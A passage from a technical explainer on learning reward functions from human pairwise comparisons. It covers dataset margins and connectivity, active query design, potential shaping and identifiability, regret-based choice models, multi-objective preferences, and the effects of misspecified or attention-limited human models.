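With the same number of comparisons, accuracy differed by eight percentage points across the datasets. SHP has the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and its accuracy was higher than that of the two safety-focused datasets. UltraFeedback has large margins and fairly high connectivity, and its accuracy was the highest.

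Four datasets are too few to separate the two causes, and HH-RLHF does slightly worse than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times its connectivity. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because the test pairs come from the same source. People who compare responses for safety may want different things from people who compare them for general usefulness, which would lower test accuracy even with perfect coverage.

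Developers can influence both quantities when they create the data. A common method generates N responses to a prompt, takes the best as the preferred response, and pairs it with a worse one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity. In the simplest version, the rejected response is an independent random draw. Suppose one response is better than 80% of random responses and another is better than 40%. When there are many possible responses, the learned reward difference between them is approximately

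(N − 1) × log(0.8/0.4),

which is 0.7 for N = 2 and 4.9 for N = 8. But with N = 8, the preferred response nearly always comes from the top of the range, so the data contain few comparisons between two middling responses. The paper recommends a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the main cost.

### Asking about pairs whose order is uncertain

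A program that can choose its questions can use Fisher information to plan them, following one of two standard rules from statistics. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for w. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty in w·ψ across all available questions.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both rules can waste answers when the goal is to predict which option in each pair is better. Suppose the program can ask about speed alone, with ψ = (1, 0), or clearance alone, with ψ = (0, 1). It estimates the weight on speed as 0.05 ± 0.20 and on clearance as 1.00 ± 0.59 (95% confidence intervals). The two standard rules favour the question about clearance because its interval is wider. But that interval lies entirely above zero, so earlier answers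 already show that the passenger wants more clearance. The interval for speed includes zero, so it is still unclear whether the passenger likes speed.

Zhao and Jun's greedy method therefore scores each question by

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward difference|.

The score is 0.15 for speed and −0.41 for clearance, so the program asks about speed. A negative score means the pair's order is already settled.

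They analyse a case with d questions, each about a single feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule that always asks about the most uncertain weight spreads its questions almost evenly across the features until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. The greedy method drops the easy features early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With ten features and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 1,000 and 110, before constant and logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² term comes from a near tie, as with the fast and roomy drives, and remains however the method chooses among these questions.

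Zhao and Jun also give a second method with a guarantee for any finite list of questions without exact ties. It divides its answers among the questions so as to minimise the largest value of

(variance of the estimated reward difference) / (true reward difference)².

The true differences are unknown, so the program starts with a warm-up based on a G-optimal design and then works in rounds. In each round, it updates its estimates, removes the pairs whose order is clear, and aims for twice the precision on the rest. At the end, it repeats all the questions from these rounds and fits the final weights to the new answers. The proof requires new answers because its confidence intervals are valid only if the questions were chosen without using the answers in the fit.

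The main term in the number of answers is proportional to the smallest achievable value of the ratio above. It matches a lower limit that applies to every method, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. The warm-up also needs a number of answers proportional to 1/γ, where γ here is the smallest p(1−p) among the available questions, so the total still includes an exponential factor even though the main term does not.

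The guarantees require far too many answers to be useful for planning. With ten features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the warm-up formula alone requires more than two million answers. In their simulation, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with a warm-up of only five answers per feature.

That simulation had 15 features and 100 pairs, of which 40 were hard, with reward differences between about 0.045 and 0.09. A pair counted as settled when its estimated order was clear by a confidence-interval test. After about 10,000 and 20,000 answers, the researchers' method had settled more pairs than any of five alternatives, including D-optimal design and random selection. The worst alternative always chose the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference. It concentrated on the hard pairs, which had very similar feature differences, so the answers gave too little information about other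 directions in feature space.

In tests on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, the greedy method consistently predicted held-out choices better than the alternatives. The tests trained a linear reward on features from a small language model, adding 50 comparisons at a time, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early on but improved little later. Asking about the closest pairs started slowly but nearly caught up.

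In a further test, the learned rewards were used to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models were used to evaluate the picks. On average, the greedy method did better than all five alternatives, but its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller than over some others, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Because the picks were evaluated by reward models, the test does not show whether people would notice the difference.

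### Why robot studies stop after tens of questions

Most of the robot studies described earlier asked each person between 10 and 20 questions per method, far fewer than the thousands in some of these calculations. Much of the gap comes from differences in the number of features and the accuracy required. The alignment score does not depend on the length of w, so only d − 1 directions matter, and the Fisher bound becomes 4(d − 1)²/(nL²). With four features, L = 5 and a squared error of 0.1 (an alignment score of about 0.95), the minimum is 15 comparisons. Lowering the error to 0.01 raises the minimum to 144.

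The minimum number of comparisons also depends heavily on the questions and the person. At L = 5 and with weights of length 1, a passenger would answer the most one-sided question the same way 99% of the time. At L = 1, they would do so only 73% of the time, and the minimum for an error of 0.1 would be 360. Robot studies often use simulated driving or arm movements that differ in obvious ways, and choosing questions by information gain favours those that people can answer reliably. A demonstration can also replace some of the questions, as in the work of Palan and colleagues.

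A robot that only has to behave well can also ignore near ties, because choosing the worse drive then loses little reward. Suppose the program asks about one pair n times and goes with the majority. The expected loss is the reward difference times the chance of choosing the worse drive. That chance falls as the difference grows, and by the normal approximation the expected loss is at most about 0.34/√n for any difference. With 46 answers, it is at most 0.05. For the fast and roomy drives, the program would still choose wrongly a quarter of the time after 46 answers, and 95% confidence would take 270.

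The user studies mostly measured whether people liked the resulting behaviour, or preferred it to another method's. Ten to 20 questions can be enough to do well on these measures while leaving the weights imprecise, as Wilde and colleagues suspected had happened with their drink-serving robot.

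## Rewards for sequences of states and actions

The linear reward w·φ gives one number to a whole trajectory. Reinforcement learning programs usually use a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, in which the car starts in state s, takes action a and ends in state s′. With step rewards, a program can plan from any state, even in situations no comparison covered. But the passenger still compares whole drives or parts of them, and different step rewards can add up to the same totals.

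The total reward of a trajectory is called its return:

G = R(step 1) + γ R(step 2) + γ² R(step 3) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 received one step from now is worth 4.5 now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. If the step reward is a weighted sum of features, the return G is still w·φ, where φ is the sum of the discounted features over all steps. The logistic choice model then uses the difference between two returns.

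### Potential shaping

Suppose a car trip has three states. The car starts on the motorway, may stop at a service station for any number of steps, and ends at its destination, after which all rewards are zero. Two possible step rewards are as follows.

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway to destination | 4 | 4 |
| Motorway to services | 0 | 9 |
| Waiting at services | 0 | −1 |
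| Services to destination | 5 | −5 |

At γ = 0.9, every complete trip has the same return under both rewards. This is true even though the first reward suggests a passenger who likes to arrive, and slightly more so after a break, while the second suggests someone who loves reaching the services and hates leaving them.

| Complete trip | Return under the first reward | Return under the second reward |
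|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 4 |
| Stop without waiting | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Stop and wait one step | 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 | 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 |
| Stop and never leave | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping. This operation gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward of each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

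In the example, the potential is 10 at the services and 0 elsewhere. Entering the services adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, leaving them subtracts 10, and waiting there does both. Along any trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, because the subtraction comes one step later and is discounted once more. Only −Φ(start) remains, because the potential of a final state is zero by definition, and on an endless trip the discount shrinks the last term towards zero.

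If the potential on the motorway were 2 instead of 0, the return of every trip would fall by 2, and no comparison between trips would change. The expected return of every policy would also fall by 2, so the best policy would stay the best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

### What unlimited comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues determine which step rewards remain possible after unlimited comparisons, for environments with finitely many states and actions and a known discount factor. They consider complete trajectories, which begin in a starting state, and fragments, which can begin in any state and have any length.

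| Comparisons | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Logistic, between fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Logistic, between complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless, between fragments | Rewards of impossible steps and the overall scale, and in some environments much more |
| Noiseless, between complete trajectories | At least the shaping and unreachable steps above, and the overall scale |

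The proof for logistic fragments uses the fact that a fragment may have length zero, and therefore a return of 0. If the passenger compares a single step with this empty fragment, the log-odds of choosing the step are β times its reward, so dividing by β gives the reward. The program can repeat this for every possible step. At β = 1, a passenger with the first reward would choose the step from the motorway to the services over the empty fragment half the time, while a passenger with the second reward would choose it 99.99% of the time.

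This proof needs fragments of different lengths, and it is hard to show a person a drive with no steps. If both options always have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step reward changes both returns equally, so the constant cannot be inferred from the answers.

The program learns less from comparisons of complete trajectories. The log-odds give the difference between any two returns, so the program learns all the returns up to one shared constant. The only ambiguity left in the step rewards is shaping. Suppose two step rewards give the same differences between returns, and two trips reach the services in the same way but continue differently. The shared beginning cancels, so both rewards also give the same difference between the two continuations. Their returns from the services onwards can therefore differ only by an amount that is the same for every continuation. That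 amount is the potential of the services, and the same argument gives a potential for every other state the car can reach.

All starting states must have the same potential because the passenger may compare trips with different starts. If some trips started at the services and the others on the motorway, a potential of 10 at the services and 0 on the motorway would lower the returns of the trips from the services by 10 relative to the others, and the passenger's answers would change.

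In the three-state example, comparisons between trips from the motorway determine only two independent numbers about the rewards for the four possible steps. The potentials of the motorway and the services account for the other two. This follows from the spanning condition, because the discounted step counts of these trips differ in only two independent directions. The comparisons also leave the reward for driving back from the services to the motorway undetermined, because no trip includes that step.

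Noiseless comparisons reveal less, because they show only the order of the returns and not the sizes of the gaps. How much the order reveals depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where the first action has a reward of 1 and the second 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so only the overall scale is unknown. In another example, every step after the first has a reward of zero. The comparisons then show that the first reward is positive, but not how large it is relative to other possible rewards.

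### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity left by logistic comparisons does not prevent us from finding an optimal policy in the same environment, because shaping does not change which policy is best and the car never takes an unreachable step.

If nothing is random and the car has one starting state, noiseless comparisons of complete trips are enough to find the best policy, because the best trip is at the top of the ranking. In a random environment they may not be enough, as the earlier example of the uncertain road showed, because chance then determines which of several trips a policy produces.

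Asking about gambles solves this problem. Suppose the passenger can choose between a trip with one step of waiting (return 4.05) and a gamble that gives either a stop without waiting (return 4.5) or the direct trip (return 4). The passenger is indifferent when the stop without waiting has a probability of 10%, since 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.05. This shows that the gap between 4 and 4.05 is a tenth of the gap between 4 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues show that reliable comparisons of all such gambles determine the step reward except for its scale, shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

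A reinforcement learning program may not find the optimal policy, so the learned reward should ideally also rank imperfect policies correctly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two step rewards rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Logistic comparisons of complete trajectories therefore determine the ranking of all policies from the given starting states. Demonstrations by a perfect expert generally do not, because they show which actions are best but not how the others compare.

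The alignment score is a poor measure for step rewards. The two rewards in the three-state example rank every policy from the motorway the same way, but their alignment score is −0.13 when each is written as a vector of four numbers. Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances called STARC, which remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, then rescale each reward to a standard size before comparing them. The STARC distance between the two rewards in the example is zero. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses little, and a large distance means that the loss is large for some pair of policies. Both guarantees hold only for the environment and discount factor used to compute the distance.

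### Moving to a new environment

Changing the discount factor alone can make harmless shaping harmful. Suppose the program learned the second reward at γ = 0.9 but then plans with γ = 0.5.

| Trip | First reward, γ = 0.5 | Second reward, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 4 |
| Stop without waiting | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Stop and never leave | 0 | 8 |

With the first reward, the car drives straight to the destination. With the second, it stays at the services forever, because the bonus for entering no longer cancels the later penalties. This could happen in practice, because deep reinforcement learning often needs a lower discount factor than the task calls for. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this need as a weakness of current methods that is probably temporary.

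A new environment may also allow new steps. If a new junction lets cars return from the services to the motorway, the comparisons contain no evidence about the reward for that step. A program that happened to give it a high reward could drive in circles. A linear reward reduces this risk if the new step has familiar features, because the weights learned from other steps apply to it too. But if the new step differs in a feature that never varied in the comparisons, the program can again rely only on its prior.

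Changing only the probabilities of known outcomes is less risky for reward functions learned from comparisons than for those learned from some other data, such as an expert's behavior. Suppose a back road is clear half the time and jammed half the time. One reward function gives 4 for a clear road and −2 for a jam, and another gives −2 for a clear road and 4 for a jam. Both average 1, so an expert who plans by expected reward would behave the same under either. In a city where the road is clear 90% of the time, the averages become 3.4 and −1.4. Someone who compares recorded trips can see whether the road was clear, so their answers would distinguish the two reward functions.

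Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger negative result for data that depend only on the expected return of each action. Whenever an action's outcome probabilities change, these data are compatible with any average reward for that action in the new environment. The theorem covers many kinds of demonstrations, but not logistic comparisons of returns, and it requires that the reward can depend on the outcome of a step as well as on the state and action.

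Collecting data in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. The environments differ in which steps are reachable or how likely each outcome is, so a reward function that fits the data from one may contradict the data from another.

### Judging a segment by its regret

All these results assume that people compare trajectories by adding up rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people often don't judge short segments of behaviour this way. In one of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second segment contains a penalty, so its summed reward is lower, but most people would probably prefer it.

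Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. Without randomness or discounting, the regret of a segment is

regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)].

The car heading for the wall has a large regret because it ends in a much worse position than it started in. The probability of choosing A follows the same logistic curve as before, with regret(B) − regret(A) replacing the difference in reward.

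In a random environment, the regret of an action is V*(s) minus the expected return of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket therefore has positive regret even if the ticket wins. Someone who judges by results might disagree. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either way, depending on their instructions and how the question is shown.

With discounting, the regret of a single step is V*(s) − [R + γV*(s′)]. The values below are for the three-state example with γ = 0.9.

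| Step | First reward | Second reward | Regret under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway to destination | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Motorway to services | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Waiting at services | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Services to destination | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Shaping does not change regret, because it shifts the value of each state by an amount that exactly cancels the change in reward. Regret-based answers therefore cannot distinguish the two reward functions, even if the passenger compares fragments. But both functions lead to the same behaviour.

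The two choice models agree if nothing is random and both segments start in the same state and run until the task is over. The driving clips in the robotics experiments started in the same state but ended while the car was still moving, so the models could disagree about them.

### What each kind of answer identifies

Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments of some fixed length determine the set of optimal policies. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A segment's regret is zero if all its actions are optimal and positive otherwise, so the top-ranked segments contain every optimal action in every state and no suboptimal ones. This is enough to construct the optimal policies. The proof uses only the ranking of segments, so it holds with or without noise, as long as people choose the segment with lower regret more than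 half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

This goal is weaker than learning the reward itself, and it concerns a single environment. Regret depends only on expected returns, so the negative result about changed outcome probabilities applies to this goal too.

Answers based on summed reward can fail to determine the optimal policies in three settings, one of which is when the answers contain no noise. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 0 and a risky one has an equal chance of winning r or losing 10. The risky action is better if r is 11 and worse if r is 9, but in both cases a person who judges by summed reward prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss. A person who judges by regret would prefer the risky action when r is 11, even if it lost, and the safe action when r is 9, even if the risky one won.

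The same failure can occur without randomness if the segments are too short. Suppose a direct route takes one step with a reward of −10, and a detour takes two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better, but it would be worse if each of its steps had a reward of −6. Comparisons between single steps can't distinguish these two cases, because a detour step has a higher reward than the direct step in both. Longer segments don't solve the problem in general, because a similar example exists for every fixed length.

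If both segments have the same length and there is no discounting, adding a constant to every step reward leaves all the answers unchanged, with or without noise. But it can change the best policy in a task that can end at different times. In a maze where each step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step reward makes each step earn 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. In experiments on such tasks, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed reward performed catastrophically unless they added a workaround. Other researchers often make every episode the same length, which also removes the problem.

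In the last setting, people compare single steps and the discount factor is unknown. In the three-state example, their answers could show that the direct route earns 4, driving to the services earns 0 and driving on from there earns 5. Stopping at the services is better than the direct route at γ = 0.9, with a return of 4.5, and worse at γ = 0.5, with a return of 2.5. Reward models for language models usually treat a whole response as a single step, but the problem could matter for a system that plans over many turns of a conversation.

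These failures are consistent with the positive results of Skalse and colleagues, who assume a known discount factor and allow fragments of different lengths. Those results depend on logistic noise, a reliance that Knox and colleagues call "an undesirable crutch".

### Evidence from people

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep costs 50. Most moves cost 1 or 2 dollars, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants first learned these amounts and practised driving the van, then compared pairs of three-step segments. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the true summed reward and regret of every segment.

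The final dataset contains 1,812 answers from 50 people. The researchers scored each model by its average log loss on answers not used to fit its scale, where lower is better.

| Model | Log loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them very well. The pairs were also not typical, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the two models disagree. In a separate test of pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), so summed reward alone does not fully explain their choices.

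The researchers then learned a reward function from the answers under each model and computed the best policy for it. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model more often led to a nearly optimal policy, one that achieved over 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, though the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more reward.

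With only the first 1,437 answers, the summed-reward model's policies did worse than random driving, so the researchers collected the remaining answers specifically to help that model. In simulations on 100 other delivery maps, each model learned from answers it had generated. The regret model led to nearly optimal policies on more maps than the summed-reward model at every training set size.

### Does regret require knowing the answer already?

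Computing regret requires V*, the return of optimal behaviour. V* depends on the reward function being learned, so in principle a program would have to solve a full planning problem for every candidate w.

Knox and colleagues reply that inverse reinforcement learning began with the same difficulty and has since made great progress on it. Their own method uses an approximation to avoid repeated planning. Before learning starts, the program prepares a set of policies and calculates the total features each would collect from every state. For any candidate w, a policy's value is then a weighted sum of those totals, and the highest value in the set is the estimate of V*. The estimate is too low if the set contains no good policy for that w.

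The method was slower than learning from summed reward, and its training was unstable. Choosing a suitable set of policies may also be hard in complex tasks. Knox and colleagues are optimistic that the method will scale, but they tested it with only six features and have not shown that it does. In a Bayesian program, the posterior may also have several peaks, because V* is the maximum of many weighted sums and the difference in regret is therefore no longer a linear function of w.

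The objection also applies to people, who can only judge by regret if they recognise good behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the common assumption that demonstrators act nearly optimally. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best route hard to work out, and the regret model still predicted the answers better. However, they had removed 93 of the 143 participants, 58 for low scores on a test of the rules and 35 for choosing at least once to hit a sheep. The remaining participants understood the task unusually well, which probably favoured the regret model.

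### Several rewards at once

Both choice models assume that a person's answers come from a single reward function. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a person with several objectives, such as speed and safety, who may decline to trade one for the other. The person can choose A, choose B, call the two equally good, or call them incomparable.

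The model gives each of the four answers a score, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The scores for A and B depend on the sum of the differences across all objectives. The score for "incomparable" rises as those differences become more spread out. If A is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on safety, the sum is zero, so the ordinary logistic model gives A and B a probability of 50% each. With typical settings, the new model could give "incomparable" a probability of 70%.

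The extra answer makes fitting harder. "Incomparable" should be likely when A is much faster and less safe, and also when A is much slower and safer, but "equally good" should be more likely halfway between. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves correctly in these extreme cases keeps the logarithms of all the answer probabilities concave, so the single-peak guarantee of the ordinary logistic model does not apply.

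Even unlimited answers don't fully determine the separate objectives. If each objective is a weighted sum of known features and the questions are varied enough, the answers determine the sum of the objectives up to a constant. They don't determine how strongly the objectives conflict, because a stronger conflict has the same effect on the answers as a greater readiness to answer "incomparable". With two objectives, the only other thing left undetermined is which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well, because some rotations of the objectives change neither their sum nor their spread.

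The policy that is best for the equally weighted sum of the objectives can always be recovered. For other weightings, the aim is a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, but the program may miss some of the true trade-offs. With three, a policy found with very unequal weights may be only approximately Pareto-optimal. With more than three, the guarantee covers only weightings close to equal.

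## When the assumed model of human answers is wrong

Every posterior described so far depends on a formula for how people answer, usually the logistic choice model applied to summed reward or to regret. If the formula is wrong, more answers still narrow the posterior, but around the weights that best fit the answers under that formula, which may not be the person's own weights.

### A passenger who ignores clearance half the time

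Suppose a passenger's weights are 1 for speed and 2 for clearance, with β = 1. In a random half of the questions, the passenger considers only speed. The program asks two questions equally often and assumes that the passenger always weighs both features.

| Question | Chance of A, weighing both | Chance of A, watching speed only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 10 m/s faster and 10 m closer, ψ = (1, −1) | 27% | 73% | 50% |
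| A is 10 m/s faster with 10 m more clearance, ψ = (1, 1) | 95% | 73% | 84% |

The overall rates have log-odds of 0 and 1.67, so the program infers that w₁ − w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1.67, which gives a weight of 0.84 for each feature. With a flat prior and 1,000 answers, the standard deviation of the weight on clearance is about 0.08, so the true value of 2 is about 15 standard deviations from the estimate. A car with the inferred weights would give up 15 metres of clearance to go 20 metres per second faster, which leaves the passenger one point worse off.

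The learned weights reproduce both rates exactly, so answers to these two questions can't reveal the mistake. A third question might not reveal it either. If the drives are equally fast and A has 10 metres more clearance, the learned weights predict that the passenger picks A 70% of the time, and the true rate is 69%. Detecting that difference would take more than 10,000 answers. For a question with ψ = (1, −2), the prediction is 30% and the true rate is 39%, so about a hundred answers would expose the error.

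*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the general rule that the posterior concentrates near the candidates whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average amount by which a candidate's log-probability for the answers falls below that of the process that produced them.

For large samples, the posterior also becomes approximately Gaussian. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves this whether the model is right or wrong, provided the log-likelihood is concave and the prior is log-concave, as with the logistic model and a Gaussian prior. But when the model is wrong, the width of the Gaussian doesn't reliably measure the uncertainty. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that the posterior variance equals the smallest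 achievable sampling variance when the model is right, and that this equality fails when the model is wrong.

The harm from a wrong model depends on the kind of error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the model is worthwhile.

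In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming the standard noisy-rational model did much more harm than the irrational behaviour. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one was too far ahead to see. Under the standard model, this choice was evidence that the larger reward was worth little. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging without being able to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A program that assumes the shopper considered both infers that they value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the program's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

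### When a single set of scores can fit the answers

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the logistic model can represent a set of choice probabilities if and only if each option can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of A over B equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair in the data. The odds of A over C must therefore equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, as in Good's derivation of the logistic formula. For a linear reward, the scores must also be a weighted sum of the features.

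The condition always holds if, for each prompt, a developer draws the winning response from one pool and independently draws the losing response from another. The fitted score of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A response that makes up 3% of the winners and 1% of the losers scores log 3, or about 1.1. The score depends only on the two pools, so if the winners come from a strong language model and the losers from a weak one, the program learns to reward resemblance to the strong model, whether or not people would prefer such responses.

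Pukdee and colleagues warn that the logistic model may be wrong when a developer creates the winner by editing the loser, because the two responses are then dependent. But the model can still fit dependent responses. For example, if people only ever compare A with B and C with D, the winner determines the loser, yet scores can still match any two choice rates. The theorem shows only that answers which fit the logistic model *could* have come from two independent pools.

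When no scores fit, training finds the closest choice probabilities the model can produce. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with simulated answers from two sources. One was logistic, and they altered the other so that no scores fit it exactly but the closest-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned scores was 0.10 for the logistic source and 0.07 for the altered one. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the logistic source and 6.6 for the altered one. Training came close to the target scores in both cases, but more data could not remove the mismatch between the model and the altered source.

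### Reward, attention and defaults

A near-even split between two options may mean that they are about equally good. It may also mean that people missed an important difference, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that choice frequencies cannot distinguish these cases. The argument has four premises:

1. Each pair has a true reward difference, which the person would arrive at after considering everything relevant.
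2. The log-odds of the answer equal a default plus attention times the reward difference. Attention is never negative. The default covers anything else that tilts the answer, such as the order of the options or an eye-catching format.
3. Attention and defaults can take different values for every pair.
4. The program observes only how often people choose each option.

Any rewards therefore fit the data, because at any levels of attention the program can set each pair's default to the observed log-odds minus attention times the reward difference. For example, if people choose the roomy drive over the fast one 60% of the time, the observed log-odds are about 0.4.

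| Explanation | Default | Attention | Reward difference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomy is slightly better | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Roomy is much better, but people rarely notice | 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Fast is better, but people lean towards roomy | 1.4 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

Attention plays the role of β here, so the ambiguity between β and the length of w now arises separately for every pair. More answers would make the estimate of the 60% more precise, but they wouldn't provide evidence for one row over another. A prior can favour one row, but the answers don't test that choice.

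The second premise comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. The theory gives this formula only for a fixed state of the evidence, and Xing applies it to average choice rates as a simplification. The conclusion hardly depends on the formula, because if the default can be set freely for each pair, almost any formula could match any data.

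The result therefore depends on leaving the defaults unrestricted. If all defaults are zero, the option that people choose more often must be the better one, which rules out the third row of the table. The sizes of the reward differences remain unknown, and an exactly even split may still hide a difference. For a linear reward, such answers give the sign of w·ψ, just as perfectly reliable answers do, so varied enough questions determine the direction of w. If attention is also the same for every pair, Xing's formula becomes the ordinary logistic model.

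Setting the defaults to zero is a strong assumption that rules out the passenger who watches only the speed. For ψ = (1, −1) and weights of (1, 2), the true reward difference is −1, but this passenger answers with log-odds of +1. With a default of zero, no positive amount of attention turns −1 into +1, so Xing's formula needs a default of at least 1 to describe this passenger.

Better questions can remove some defaults. If people lean towards whichever drive they see first, the program can show each pair in both orders and average the log-odds of choosing A, which cancels the leaning. Swapping the order does not remove a leaning towards a property of the options themselves, such as a confident tone. Xing points out that logistic scores can represent such a leaning perfectly, so a good fit does not rule it out.

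Economists have found other restrictions that help. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) cites a condition under which choice rates reveal which of two comparisons is harder. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time, A over C 70% and B over C 60%. If people choose the better option at least half the time in every comparison, A is the best and C the worst, so A and C have the largest reward gap. But people choose A less often over C than over B, so A must be harder to compare with C than with B. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) instead identifies preferences by restricting which combinations of options people consider together.

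### How uneven attention can reverse a ranking

Even with zero defaults, a program that ignores differences in attention can rank the options wrongly. Xing gives an example with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority picks the better option in every pair. But if all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting logistic scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A because of B's large majority over C.

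These rates fail the odds condition, since odds of 1.5 to 1 and 7.4 to 1 would require A to beat C by about 11 to 1. Xing looked for such failures in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent was 4.2% of the total, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). Allowing for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, so a single score per chatbot is a close approximation.

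The misfit also need not come from limited attention, since the votes combine many people and prompts, which can produce the same pattern. The evidence was weaker (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side instead of leaving them out.

Like a low β, low attention makes answers less informative. A rule that selects evenly split questions could waste many of them on differences that people don't notice.

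### Directing attention

Health economists use the term "attribute non-attendance" for ignoring some features of the options when choosing. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* tries to separate this behavior from real differences in taste. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, a survey of the Chinese public, an estimated 9.5% of respondents considered all four features of a vaccine, and an estimated 73% ignored the price. These estimates come from a statistical model of the choices, so they depend on the model's assumptions about who overlooked the price and who did not care about it.

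*How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* recommends questions in which the two options share the same level of some features, because people then ignore fewer of the other features. For the motorway passenger, some questions would hold speed equal and others clearance, and the program needs both kinds to learn both weights. This approach assumes that people weigh a feature the same way when little else differs. Telling people which feature to look at, as Merker and colleagues did, carries a similar risk, because the hint may make the feature seem more important.

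*Lost in the crowd?* measures attention more directly, by tracking people's eyes as they answer questions with different numbers of features. Eye-tracking can show that someone never looked at the price, but not that someone who looked at it took it into account.

### Groups that disagree

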